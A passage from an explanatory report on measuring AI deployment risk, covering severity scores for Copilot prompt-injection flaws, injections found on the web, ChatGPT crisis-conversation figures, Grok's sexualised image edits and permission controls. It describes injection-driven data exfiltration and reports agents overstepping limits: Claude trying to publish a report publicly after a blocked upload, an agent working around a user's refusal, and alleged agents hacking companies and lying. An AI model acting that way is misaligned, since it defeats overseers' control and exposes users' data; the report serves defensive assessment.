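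The final decision has a similar weakness. GuardedAct carries out a repair without asking if its confidence in reversing it is at least 0.6. It calculates this as:

confidence = 1 − (damage ÷ largest damage among the proposed repairs) × (1 − reversibility)

Cai and colleagues set reversibility at 0.90 for undoing a configuration change and 0.10 for a restart. The formula divides the damage by the largest value among the current proposals, so the ratio can never exceed 1. The confidence for undoing a configuration change therefore can't fall below 0.90, and the repair always goes ahead, however much disruption the simulation predicts. That may be reasonable if the repair really is that easy to reverse, but the decision then depends on the fixed reversibility score, which Cai and colleagues derived from 30 hand-labelled recovery records.

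The simulation can't reproduce everything that happens in a live system, and the map of dependencies may be incomplete. A repair can also look safe in the simulation because it targets the wrong service.

This method suits outages because an operator can measure slow responses and failed requests. An office assistant that leaks a contract doesn't slow anything down, so its assessor has no comparable measurement and must again judge sensitivity and scope. Parisel uses "blast radius" in yet another sense, to mean the distance between two actions in a company's structure. Reading a file and deleting it have a distance of zero because both concern the same file, and Parisel states that the distance does not measure severity. A blast radius of 0.36 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which definition was used.

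### Why severity scores disagree

Security teams already score software flaws from 0 to 10 using the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS), a standard that the nonprofit FIRST owns and manages. News reports usually give the *base score*, which describes qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and across users' environments. A second group of metrics covers things that change over time, such as whether a fix exists. The integration footprint would belong among the *environmental metrics*, which describe what is unique to a particular user's environment.

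Microsoft's base scores for three of the Copilot attacks show how little the base score depends on the footprint. The CoSnitch score comes from Microsoft's record for that attack, and the SearchLeak score comes from Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The EchoLeak score comes from Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a copy of the EchoLeak entry. Microsoft gave the SearchLeak and EchoLeak entries the same title. In the table, integrity means that data stays correct, and availability means that people can still use the service.

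| | EchoLeak | CoSnitch | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's base score | 9.3 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Band on the CVSS scale | Critical | High | Medium |
| Victim has to do something, such as click | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harm extends beyond the flawed component's own security boundary | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | High | None |
| Loss of availability | None | High | None |

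All three have the highest rating for loss of confidentiality, although SearchLeak exposed company files and CoSnitch exposed only a consumer's own accounts. The base score has no higher rating for exposing the finance director's files than for exposing one person's inbox.

The 2.3-point difference between CoSnitch and SearchLeak comes entirely from the ratings for integrity and availability. CoSnitch could plant false entries in Copilot's memory, which explains some loss of integrity. The high rating for availability is harder to understand. In its record of the flaw, Microsoft classifies the impact as information disclosure and does not explain the ratings.

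Microsoft also rates severity on its own scale. It called SearchLeak critical, although the flaw's CVSS score is only medium. The score is modest partly because the attack required a click, which is the reason given in The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, but the same flaw without the click would still score only 7.5, well below critical. People easily mix up the two scales. United Nations University, for example, describes CoSnitch as "CVSS 8.8 (Critical)", but 8.8 is in the high band of CVSS, and "critical" is Microsoft's own rating.

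Different analysts can also give the same flaw different base scores. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, but Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* shows a score of 7.5 from the US vulnerability database, whose analysts did not count any loss of integrity or any harm beyond the component's own boundary. Microsoft scored SearchLeak 6.5, but the change history in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an entry on a vulnerability-tracking site, records a second analysis that also comes to 7.5. That analysis assumed that the victim did not have to do anything, although the attack needed a click. The Next Web, however, reported that the database agreed with Microsoft's score. If the tracking site is right, the alternative analyses gave both flaws the same score, while Microsoft's scores are 2.8 points apart.

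The environmental metrics let an organisation adjust the base score for its own circumstances, including how much it needs the affected system to keep data confidential. Under CVSS 3.1, which Microsoft used, and ignoring the time-related metrics, SearchLeak's score would rise from 6.5 to 8.3 at an organisation with a high need for confidentiality and fall to 4.7 at one with a low need. This 3.6-point range is wider than the gap between any two of Microsoft's scores for the three attacks.

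Microsoft could not have made this adjustment for its customers, because each would need a different one. Its record for CoSnitch shows an environmental score of 0.0, evidently because nobody filled it in. Customers had little reason to make the adjustment themselves afterwards, since Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers. An organisation can still ask in advance what a similar flaw would expose in its own version of the product.

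A newer version of the system makes unadjusted scores more cautious. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), a score with no information about threats or the user's environment is calculated using the worst case for both. An organisation that adds this information can therefore lower the score but not raise it. Scores under the older version start from a middling assumption and can go up or down.

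None of these numbers includes the chance that an attack will happen. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, stresses that CVSS measures severity and should not be the only tool for assessing risk. A separate system, EPSS, estimates the probability of seeing attempts to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Exploit Intel's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* puts that probability at about 0.5% for SearchLeak. Microsoft has already fixed SearchLeak, so even a real attempt would now fail, and the figure is little help in judging the next flaw.

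### How often attackers try

Some evidence about prompt injection in general comes from searching for hostile instructions that people have already planted. In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a study of injections on public web pages by Brunner, Liu and Pande. They searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, for common phrases such as "if you are an AI". They then had the Gemini model judge the intent of what they found and checked the results by hand, because most of the initial matches were harmless, such as research papers and blog posts explaining prompt injection.

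Most of the real injections were not meant to hurt anyone. They included pranks to change an AI assistant's tone, requests to add useful context to a summary, promotions for businesses, and attempts to keep AI agents away, one of which led them to a page that never finished loading. Google found a small number aimed at stealing data and several aimed at deleting all the files on the user's machine. It thought the deletion command it examined was unlikely to succeed, and saw little sign of attackers using the more advanced methods that researchers had published.

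Google reported that the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not give the number of pages, so the rise could represent a few pages or a great many. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated, because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

The search method may partly explain why the attacks looked so crude. The study started from the best-known phrases, which a careful attacker would avoid, and Google acknowledges that it might have missed uncommon ones. The archive also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login.

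A second study that month, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reports more than 15,000 confirmed injections across 1.2 billion web addresses, according to a summary of the paper. That is about one for every 80,000 addresses, so an agent that opened 1,000 pages a day at random would encounter one roughly every 80 days. If Google's findings are typical, it would usually be a prank or an advertisement.

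Real agents don't open pages at random, so this rate could be much too high or too low for a given agent. An agent that reads only a few well-run news sites may never encounter an injection, while one that compares small suppliers might encounter them often, since those suppliers have a reason to influence its recommendation. The rate is even less informative about email. EchoLeak and the ReLeak attacks on Copilot began with a message to the victim, and archives of public web pages don't contain such messages. Someone who wants a particular company's merger plans can send an injection directly to its staff, however rare injections are on the web.

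The web studies also don't cover mistakes an agent makes without an attacker. How likely an agent is to misread a request or pay the wrong invoice depends on its model and the work it does. A company can get some evidence from trial runs and from records of the agent's past actions, if those records distinguish the agent's actions from its user's.

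## Allowing for who uses the system and who else it affects

A chatbot that tends to agree with its users does little harm to someone who asks whether a blue tie suits them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that aircraft overhead are stealing their thoughts. Agreeing with that user could be dangerous for them, so OpenAI trains its models to answer such a message kindly without agreeing with it.

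The model and its permissions could be identical in both conversations. To compare the risks, an assessor has to ask how many people a behaviour will reach and how easily it could hurt them. The behaviour may also hurt people who never chose to use the system. When Varonis tested CoSnitch, for example, Copilot sent out the address of someone whose only involvement was writing to the user.

### Counting the people exposed

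In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. That gives:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1.2 million people a week

If a company gave a chatbot to 2,000 employees and the same rate held, the expected number would be 0.0015 × 2,000 = 3.

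ChatGPT's rate might well not hold for other systems. Its users include teenagers and people who are out of work, and many write to it in private. Employees may suspect that their employer can read what they type, so someone in a crisis may be less likely to mention it to a work assistant. A counselling service with 2,000 clients would probably see far more than three cases. The figure is also weekly, and different people may be at risk in different weeks, so the company could have more than three cases over a year.

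Even for ChatGPT, the rate is uncertain. OpenAI warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods improved, and that its detection system wrongly flags some conversations. It compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. In a population of a million where one person in 10,000 has the disease, a test that is right 99% of the time would find about 99 of the 100 ill people, but it would also flag nearly 10,000 healthy ones. A detector can also miss people, so the true number could be above or below 1.2 million.

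OpenAI has since reported more users. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number above 900 million in February 2026, and *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a "collective" 1.2 billion in September, which may include people who use OpenAI's other products. At the old rate, 1.2 billion users would mean 1.8 million people a week. But neither announcement gave a new rate, and people who joined in the past year may differ from earlier users.

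These figures don't count people harmed. Some of the 1.2 million may have received a reply that helped them. To estimate harm, an assessor would need to know how many received a bad reply and how many of those were worse off for it. OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide. The other 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million to estimate bad outcomes per week, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their high likelihood of producing bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

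The number of users also affects which safeguards are practical. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) announced a feature that lets adult users nominate someone for OpenAI to notify if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. Trained staff review each case before OpenAI sends a notification, and they aim to do so within an hour. To review all 1.2 million people each week, staff would have to handle about 7,100 cases an hour. At five minutes each, that would take roughly 600 reviewers on duty day and night.

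OpenAI's actual workload for this feature is presumably much smaller, since users have to opt in. Still, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at the company that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. An employer with three cases a week could have a trained person review each one.

### Users who are easier to harm

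Average use can be a poor measure of risk, because most of the harm may fall on a small group of heavy users. OpenAI's first report on teenage users, published in October 2026, found that they used ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and that fewer than 2% of them had used it for more than three hours without a break, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026).

Short periods of use may also be harmful. Laura Zimmerman of the children's media watchdog Common Sense Media pointed out that ChatGPT can do a pupil's homework in seconds, so even 15 minutes a day could have a big effect on a teenager's development (*States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, Associated Press story in AsiaOne, 2026).

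Testers can imitate vulnerable users to find out how a model treats them. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI evaluator, published the results of more than 50,000 simulated conversations between people in a mental health crisis and 77 variants of AI models. The newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes responded poorly when suicide came up in creative writing or roleplay.

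This evidence about the model applies wherever a company uses that model in a similar way, but it can't show how many people in crisis a particular product will attract. The models still had trouble when users wrote about suicide as fiction, and a storytelling app could attract many more of these users than an office assistant would.

### Grok's image editing on X

The clearest case of a system harming people who had not chosen to use it began in December 2025. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, could alter a photograph of a real person to remove their clothes, put them in a bikini or place them in a sexual pose. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* recounts that apps for undressing women in photographs had already appeared around 2019.

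Grok also had an account on X, the social network that xAI owns. Users could ask the account to alter someone's picture, and it would post the result publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, traced the surge in requests to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days from that date, the account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

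The person in the picture might never have used Grok. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" about an image of herself and said she had not given permission. The targets included actresses, musicians and people who appeared to be ordinary users of X.

Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The table shows how three of them did it: Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times; the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit; and Bouchaud (2026), reporting for the research group AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed*.

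| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the images | 1–7 January | 29 December–8 January | 25 December–1 January |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random | About 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | Anyone in minimal attire |
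| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Applying the resulting share, 41%, to all 4.4 million images gave an estimate of 1.8 million sexual images of women. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and, from that, estimated that roughly 3 million of about 4.6 million images were sexualised.

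The center's estimate for children, 23,338 images, is less precise than it looks because it is scaled up from 101 images in the sample, each standing for about 231 on X. Chance variation in the sample alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and the uncertainty is greater still if age can't be judged reliably from a picture. Bouchaud's report used Google's Gemini model to judge age and found that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That share would imply a much larger number, but it includes 18-year-olds and images that were not sexual.

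Other estimates differ even more. TechSpot reported a calculation that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the detection company Copyleaks counted about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the posts it observed on 31 December. The center's total equals 190 a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Copyleaks called its figure conservative, and it counted only nonconsensual images. The larger totals are based on what the images showed, so they probably include some pictures of people who had consented. Even so, the lowest estimate in the table is about 200,000 images a day.

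### Restrictions on the public account

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation on the network to people who paid for certain features, so fewer people could use the tool. Conger and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the number of images, and nothing in their account suggests that xAI had changed the model itself that day.

X went further on 14 January and stopped anyone from using Grok's public account to put real people in revealing clothing. Afterwards, Grok mostly did not act on requests for bikinis but still put people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. X also promised to block such images elsewhere in Grok, but only in places where they are illegal.

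People could still make sexual images in private on Grok's own app and website. These offered a similar ability to the public account but didn't automatically post the results to a mass audience, so they provide a rough comparison. They could still cause serious harm. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse material from the internet, had found that people used the standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. But nobody outside xAI can count the images users make in private, so the private and public totals can't be compared.

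It is also hard to tell whether similar image models without a public account caused similar harm. Conger and colleagues compare Grok's account with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people. At its peak in 2023, the forum hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people. The Times estimates that Grok's account posted that many sexualised images about every five hours. But a video may be much more explicit than a picture of someone in a bikini, and the forum's total excludes anything people made but kept private.

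A better comparison would use two image models that agree to the same requests, only one of which posts its results in public. If the model that doesn't post publicly also refused to undress people, either difference could explain its lower count. The surge on X does not isolate the audience's effect either. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the editing feature was new, so some of the increase may have come from people discovering it.

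The evidence does support a narrower claim, that Grok put an undressing tool in front of a mass audience, free and with examples constantly on display. Such tools had existed for years, but Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said that earlier ones had never had such distribution, ease of use or integration with a large platform. Public posting added a further harm, because strangers could see the image and pass it on. Grok does not account for all such abuse on X. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem there goes "much further than Grok", and quotes a post asking readers whether they would like to see a neighbour without clothes.

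### Restrictions by age and by setting

Some companies and institutions have responded to this kind of risk by changing who may use a system. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced in 2025 that it would remove open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. In an apology to those users, quoted in ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, the company called the change "the right thing to do" given the questions people had raised about teenagers and AI. Adults kept the feature, so the company had judged the same product acceptable for adults but not for under-18s.

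Other developers have set different age limits. Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude. OpenAI accepts users from 13, but those under 18 need a parent's permission. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which limits conversations on sensitive subjects and lets parents link their account to their child's. This mode turns on if the user gives an age under 18 or OpenAI's system estimates that they are that young.

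Rules that depend on a user's age work only if the company can tell how old the user is. Zimmerman doubts that OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers or children. A wrong guess can give a 15-year-old the adult version or restrict an adult who needs frank information.

The safeguards for the restricted group also have to work. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, used more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay as advertised. But when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, no alert reached the parent. The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

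OpenAI disputed the test, saying that linked accounts can take several hours to activate and that most of the tests had probably finished before then. According to 凤凰网, Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had produced a notification. Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, a parent who sets up the alerts because of an urgent worry may get none for the first few hours.

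School districts can restrict who uses AI without judging any particular product. In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, both announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* The districts were considering much the same models, but New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

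A ban of this kind applies to a carefully designed tutor as much as to a chatbot that writes essays on request. It is simple to explain, and a district does not have to test each new model. But a district can't control what pupils use on their own phones at home, and use at home may matter more for harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June, and in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office called its suit the first such case by a state.

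The eight states suing OpenAI argue that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, coached people to kill themselves, and helped people plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents or the authorities.

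Most of these alleged harms require no connection except a person who reads the answer. If the allegations are true, the victims include people hurt in violent attacks who may never have used ChatGPT. The states make a similar complaint about agents, accusing OpenAI of creating rogue models that hacked into other companies and lied to human users.

The states argue that all the conduct they allege violates consumer protection law, because the harms were foreseeable and OpenAI misled people about how well it tested its product. OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It also said it was reviewing "misaligned models" in response to the concerns about agents, and had found nothing close to the incident discovered in July, in which an AI agent hacked into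 another AI company.

The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true. AsiaOne notes that the allegations may all concern events before OpenAI introduced the teenage version in August, although the states doubt that the newer version is any safer. Because a consumer protection case depends heavily on what a company told its customers, the states could win without proving how often ChatGPT harms anyone.

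### Total harm and harm per user

The states also point out that ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market. A product that popular will attract more complaints than its rivals even if it is no more dangerous to each person who uses it. This is a fair objection to judging risk by the number of users, since that number measures a product's success as much as its danger. Separating two quantities answers part of it:

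total harm = number of users × average harm per user

Suppose one chatbot seriously harms 20 of its 2,000 users, and another harms 1,200 of its 1.2 billion. The second harms 60 times as many people, but a user of the first is 10,000 times as likely to be harmed. Someone choosing between the two would care about the harm per user, while a public health agency would also have to care about the total.

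A product's use can grow while its rate of bad replies falls. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut undesirable replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If a product's use grew by half while its rate of bad replies fell by that much, the total number of bad replies would fall by about half (1.5 × 0.35 = 0.525).

Total harm is also the better guide to how much a fix is worth. A fix that prevents one serious injury a week for every million users would prevent 1,200 a week among 1.2 billion people, but only about one every ten years among 2,000 employees. The developer could justify spending a great deal on it, while the employer probably could not.

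An assessor who multiplies a small harm by 800 million users should multiply the small benefits by 800 million too, and for many products the total benefit may be much larger. However, the evidence on both the harms and the benefits is limited. Anthropic found that people's messages typically became more positive during conversations in which they sought advice, counselling or company from Claude. This is encouraging, but a more positive tone at the end of a chat doesn't prove a lasting benefit, and a few people could get much worse even if people typically improve.

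The formula is least reliable when users affect one another or people outside the system. Each picture that Grok posted could give other users the idea of asking for one, so the harm per user may have risen as the audience grew. The harms and benefits also went to different people. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, in a post that did not mention the images. A single total would set the entertainment of the people making the pictures against the distress of the women in them, who got nothing in return. An assessment that lists harm to outsiders separately shows that one group was harmed for another's benefit.

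## Narrowing permissions and measuring the effect

X reduced the number of sexualised images on Grok's public account by limiting who could ask for them. A company can also keep the same users and model but restrict what the assistant can access and do. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, names three causes of excessive agency: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. An assistant meant to summarise its owner's mail has excessive functionality if it can also delete messages, excessive permissions if its account can open colleagues' mailboxes, and excessive autonomy if it sends replies that nobody has checked.

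OWASP, a software security nonprofit, applies the term "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", so it covers accidental errors as well as attacks.

### Removing connectors and single actions

The most drastic remedy is to disconnect a service, such as a mailbox. This lowers both the chance of an attack and the damage from one, but the assistant can no longer help the user with their mail.

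A company can reduce this drawback by connecting a service only for the people who need it. Clinton explains that in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, administrators can enable a connector for particular roles, and each user then authorises their own account. Disconnecting a service can restrict access less than it seems to, because the assistant may keep material from the service in its memory, and another connector may give access to copies of the same files.

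Removing single actions preserves more of the benefit. In Claude's enterprise products, administrators can let an assistant draft documents but not send them, or search files but not delete them. Clinton advises a company that fears losing its production database to remove the delete action entirely. This limits destruction but doesn't reduce the risk of theft. Removing "send" closes one route for theft and stops the assistant from writing to outsiders in its owner's name, but a person then has to send each message. Clinton considers drafts without automatic sending "an excellent default" for a personal agent that handles email and also reads web search results.

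Removing an action from an agent's permissions fails if the agent can get the same result another way. An assistant that can't delete a file but can edit it may still be able to erase its contents. An agent that controls an engineer's browser can delete a record through the website, as Clinton acknowledges about Claude for Chrome. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues more broadly that fine-grained limits suit agents with clearly defined tools but fit poorly with agents that operate a browser, computer or phone. It is much easier to write a rule for a "delete file" tool than for every click that might delete a file.

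An agent may look for another route to the same result even when no attacker is directing it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped it. Models may also choose a more powerful tool than a task requires, which is another reason to remove unneeded tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) investigates this problem.

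### Shortening the life of credentials

The thieves in the Drift case used stored access tokens until Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled them. If each token had expired after an hour, the thieves would have had much less time to use their copies, although they might have collected new tokens if they could still get into the place where the tokens were stored. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that are valid only for one task and one service. For example, an agent checking invoices would get a credential that only gives access to the purchase orders and expires when the work is done.

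A company can also keep credentials away from the agent. In Claude Cowork's remote sessions, the agent runs in a temporary, isolated environment that never contains the connector tokens. A separate server adds the real token to each outgoing request, so someone who takes over the environment can't copy a token from it.

Neither measure does much to stop an attacker who hijacks an agent mid-task. The agent's key is still valid, and the server will attach a token to a harmful request as readily as to a useful one. Short-lived keys limit how long the access lasts and how widely a thief can use it. But the company has to run a system that issues and renews the keys, and a long job may stop halfway if a renewal fails.

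Cancelling access in an emergency also takes more than one step. OpenAI warns that stopping a task may leave a token valid at another service, while cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Incident responders have to do both, then check that nothing is still running.

### Limiting outward destinations

Clinton calls a list of permitted destinations "your strongest control against prompt injection". All traffic leaving the agent's environment goes through a checkpoint that the agent can't reconfigure and that allows only requests to addresses the company has chosen. An attacker may still use a hostile document to trick the model into collecting the merger plans, but must also find a way to get them out.

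Restricting an agent to approved websites limits theft. It can't stop the agent from deleting a folder, paying the wrong supplier or giving its user a false answer. It also makes the agent less useful for research, since somebody has to approve each new website.

Even if a system can send data only to a list of permitted destinations, an attacker may have an account on a permitted site, or a permitted service may pass the data along. Clinton's claim that such a list leaves "nowhere attacker-controlled to send anything" is therefore too strong. In SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks, data left Copilot through Microsoft's own Bing. A short list is safer than a long one, but whoever writes it needs to ask who else can receive data at each destination.

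A setting can also cover less than its name suggests. Atlassian's assistant Rovo works across products including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published in August 2026, reports a test in which a user uploaded a file containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo sent Jira and Confluence data to an outside server without asking for approval, even though the organisation had turned off web search. That setting did not disable a separate tool for opening web addresses.

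The Hacker News (2026) points out that this finding rests on PromptArmor's work alone. Atlassian's documentation doesn't specify whether the setting should cover requests of this kind, so an administrator could reasonably have misread it. As of 8 August, there was still no confirmation of a fix. In SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian's Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*, which covers the separate RovoBlast flaw, Atlassian said it was working with customers on protective controls and advised them to check that any content they give its apps comes from a trusted source. That advice is hard to follow for people who use an assistant to avoid reading every document closely.

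Administrators can block Rovo for particular apps instead, but if a site runs several apps from the Jira family, Rovo's chat and search stay available until the administrator blocks all of them. Administrators should therefore test a restriction after switching it on. OpenAI recommends testing plausible ways around a control as well as its normal operation.

### Requiring approval

Some jobs require a dangerous action, such as sending money to pay invoices. A person who reviews each payment can catch attacks as well as ordinary errors, such as incorrect bank details for a supplier, so approval is the most flexible of these controls. OpenAI advises companies to require an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers.

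Approval requests use up the reviewer's limited attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term *approval fatigue* for when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

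A better test includes a request that people should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but about 5% did when it came after 50 or more other requests.

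The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than someone protecting their own code. Anthropic also published the study to support a product change that replaces most of these requests with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands, far more than the testers did, but let 116 through. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

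Smaller studies by other researchers found the same habit. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found, before a user study of 16 people, that only three of them read permission requests carefully, while 13 chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and judged that user review had contributed to 105. In most of those cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In others, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even a careful reader might have approved it.

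Choosing "always allow" also removes the approval step for every later request it covers, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes as silently widening what the user trusts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without an approval request, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Someone who assessed such a deployment from its default settings would count an approval step that the user had removed.

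An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried on by another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

Companies can make human review more useful by requesting approval less often and giving reviewers more information each time. OpenAI suggests showing the proposed effect, the resource it would change and the destination, so that someone approving a payment sees the amount and the recipient. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many users who reject a plan may just want the work done differently, but they have evidently read it.

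### An experiment that assumes the model has failed

When an attack on an agent fails, it is often unclear whether the model resisted or the permissions stopped it. Muruaga removed this ambiguity by assuming the model had already failed to resist. The experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and chat systems and plants an attacker's instructions in what the agent reads. The benchmark scores whether the agent finished the task and whether the attack succeeded.

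In Muruaga's version, the test software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker had already persuaded the model to make it. Muruaga ran 609 combinations of task and attack, once without protection and once with a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway enforces the blast-radius budget described earlier, but most of the protection in this test came from two of its other checks. One compares each action with the session's declared purpose, and the other refuses certain combinations of actions.

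| Setting | What the attacker's call did | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Sent data by email | 90.0% | 0% |
| Office | Deleted files or emails | 48.8% | 5.0% |
| Office | Created calendar events | 97.5% | 30.0% |
| Banking | Sent money | 75.0% | 0% |
| Banking | Changed a scheduled payment | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Banking | Changed the password | 87.5% | 0% |
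| Travel | Sent data by email | 90.0% | 0% |
| Travel | Made bookings or calendar events | 86.7% | 0% |
| Chat | Posted data to an outside web page | 100% | 0% |
| Chat | Sent data in a direct message | 100% | 0% |
| Chat | Removed a user | 0% | 0% |
| Chat | Opened a web page | 100% | 0% |

With the gateway, the success rate for theft, which Muruaga defines to include sending money, fell to zero in all four settings, from between 75% and 100%. Across the four settings combined, the rate for destruction fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and the rate for manipulation, such as changing a booking or a scheduled payment, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. The combined destruction figures include the attempts to remove a chat user, which failed even without the gateway. Some other unprotected attacks failed because the inserted call ran before the agent had fetched the data it needed.

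Eighteen attacks got past the gateway. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same kind of action as the user. If someone asks an assistant to arrange a meeting, the declared purpose has to allow new calendar events, and the gateway can't distinguish the attacker's event from the user's. The other four were able to delete files because Muruaga's rules did not forbid reading followed by deleting.

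Muruaga separately measured how much the restrictions reduced task completion, using a stronger model and 949 combinations of task and attack. In the strict setting, where the gateway refused anything that needed approval, the share of users' tasks the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points. When a simulated person granted those approvals, it fell by 8.6 points. The loss with simulated approvals varied widely by type of task, with completion of office tasks falling from 96.2% to 86.7% and completion of travel tasks staying at about 60%. A real reviewer would take time to answer and would sometimes answer wrongly, so 8.6 points is probably an optimistic estimate.

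This is strong evidence that authority matters independently of the model, since the attacker's call was the same in both conditions. It is weaker evidence about what an ordinary company would achieve, because Muruaga wrote rules for each simulated setting and corrected faulty ones before the final runs. The inserted attack also came at one fixed point, whereas a real attacker might spread harmful steps through a long session.

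### Why separate permissions miss "read, then send"

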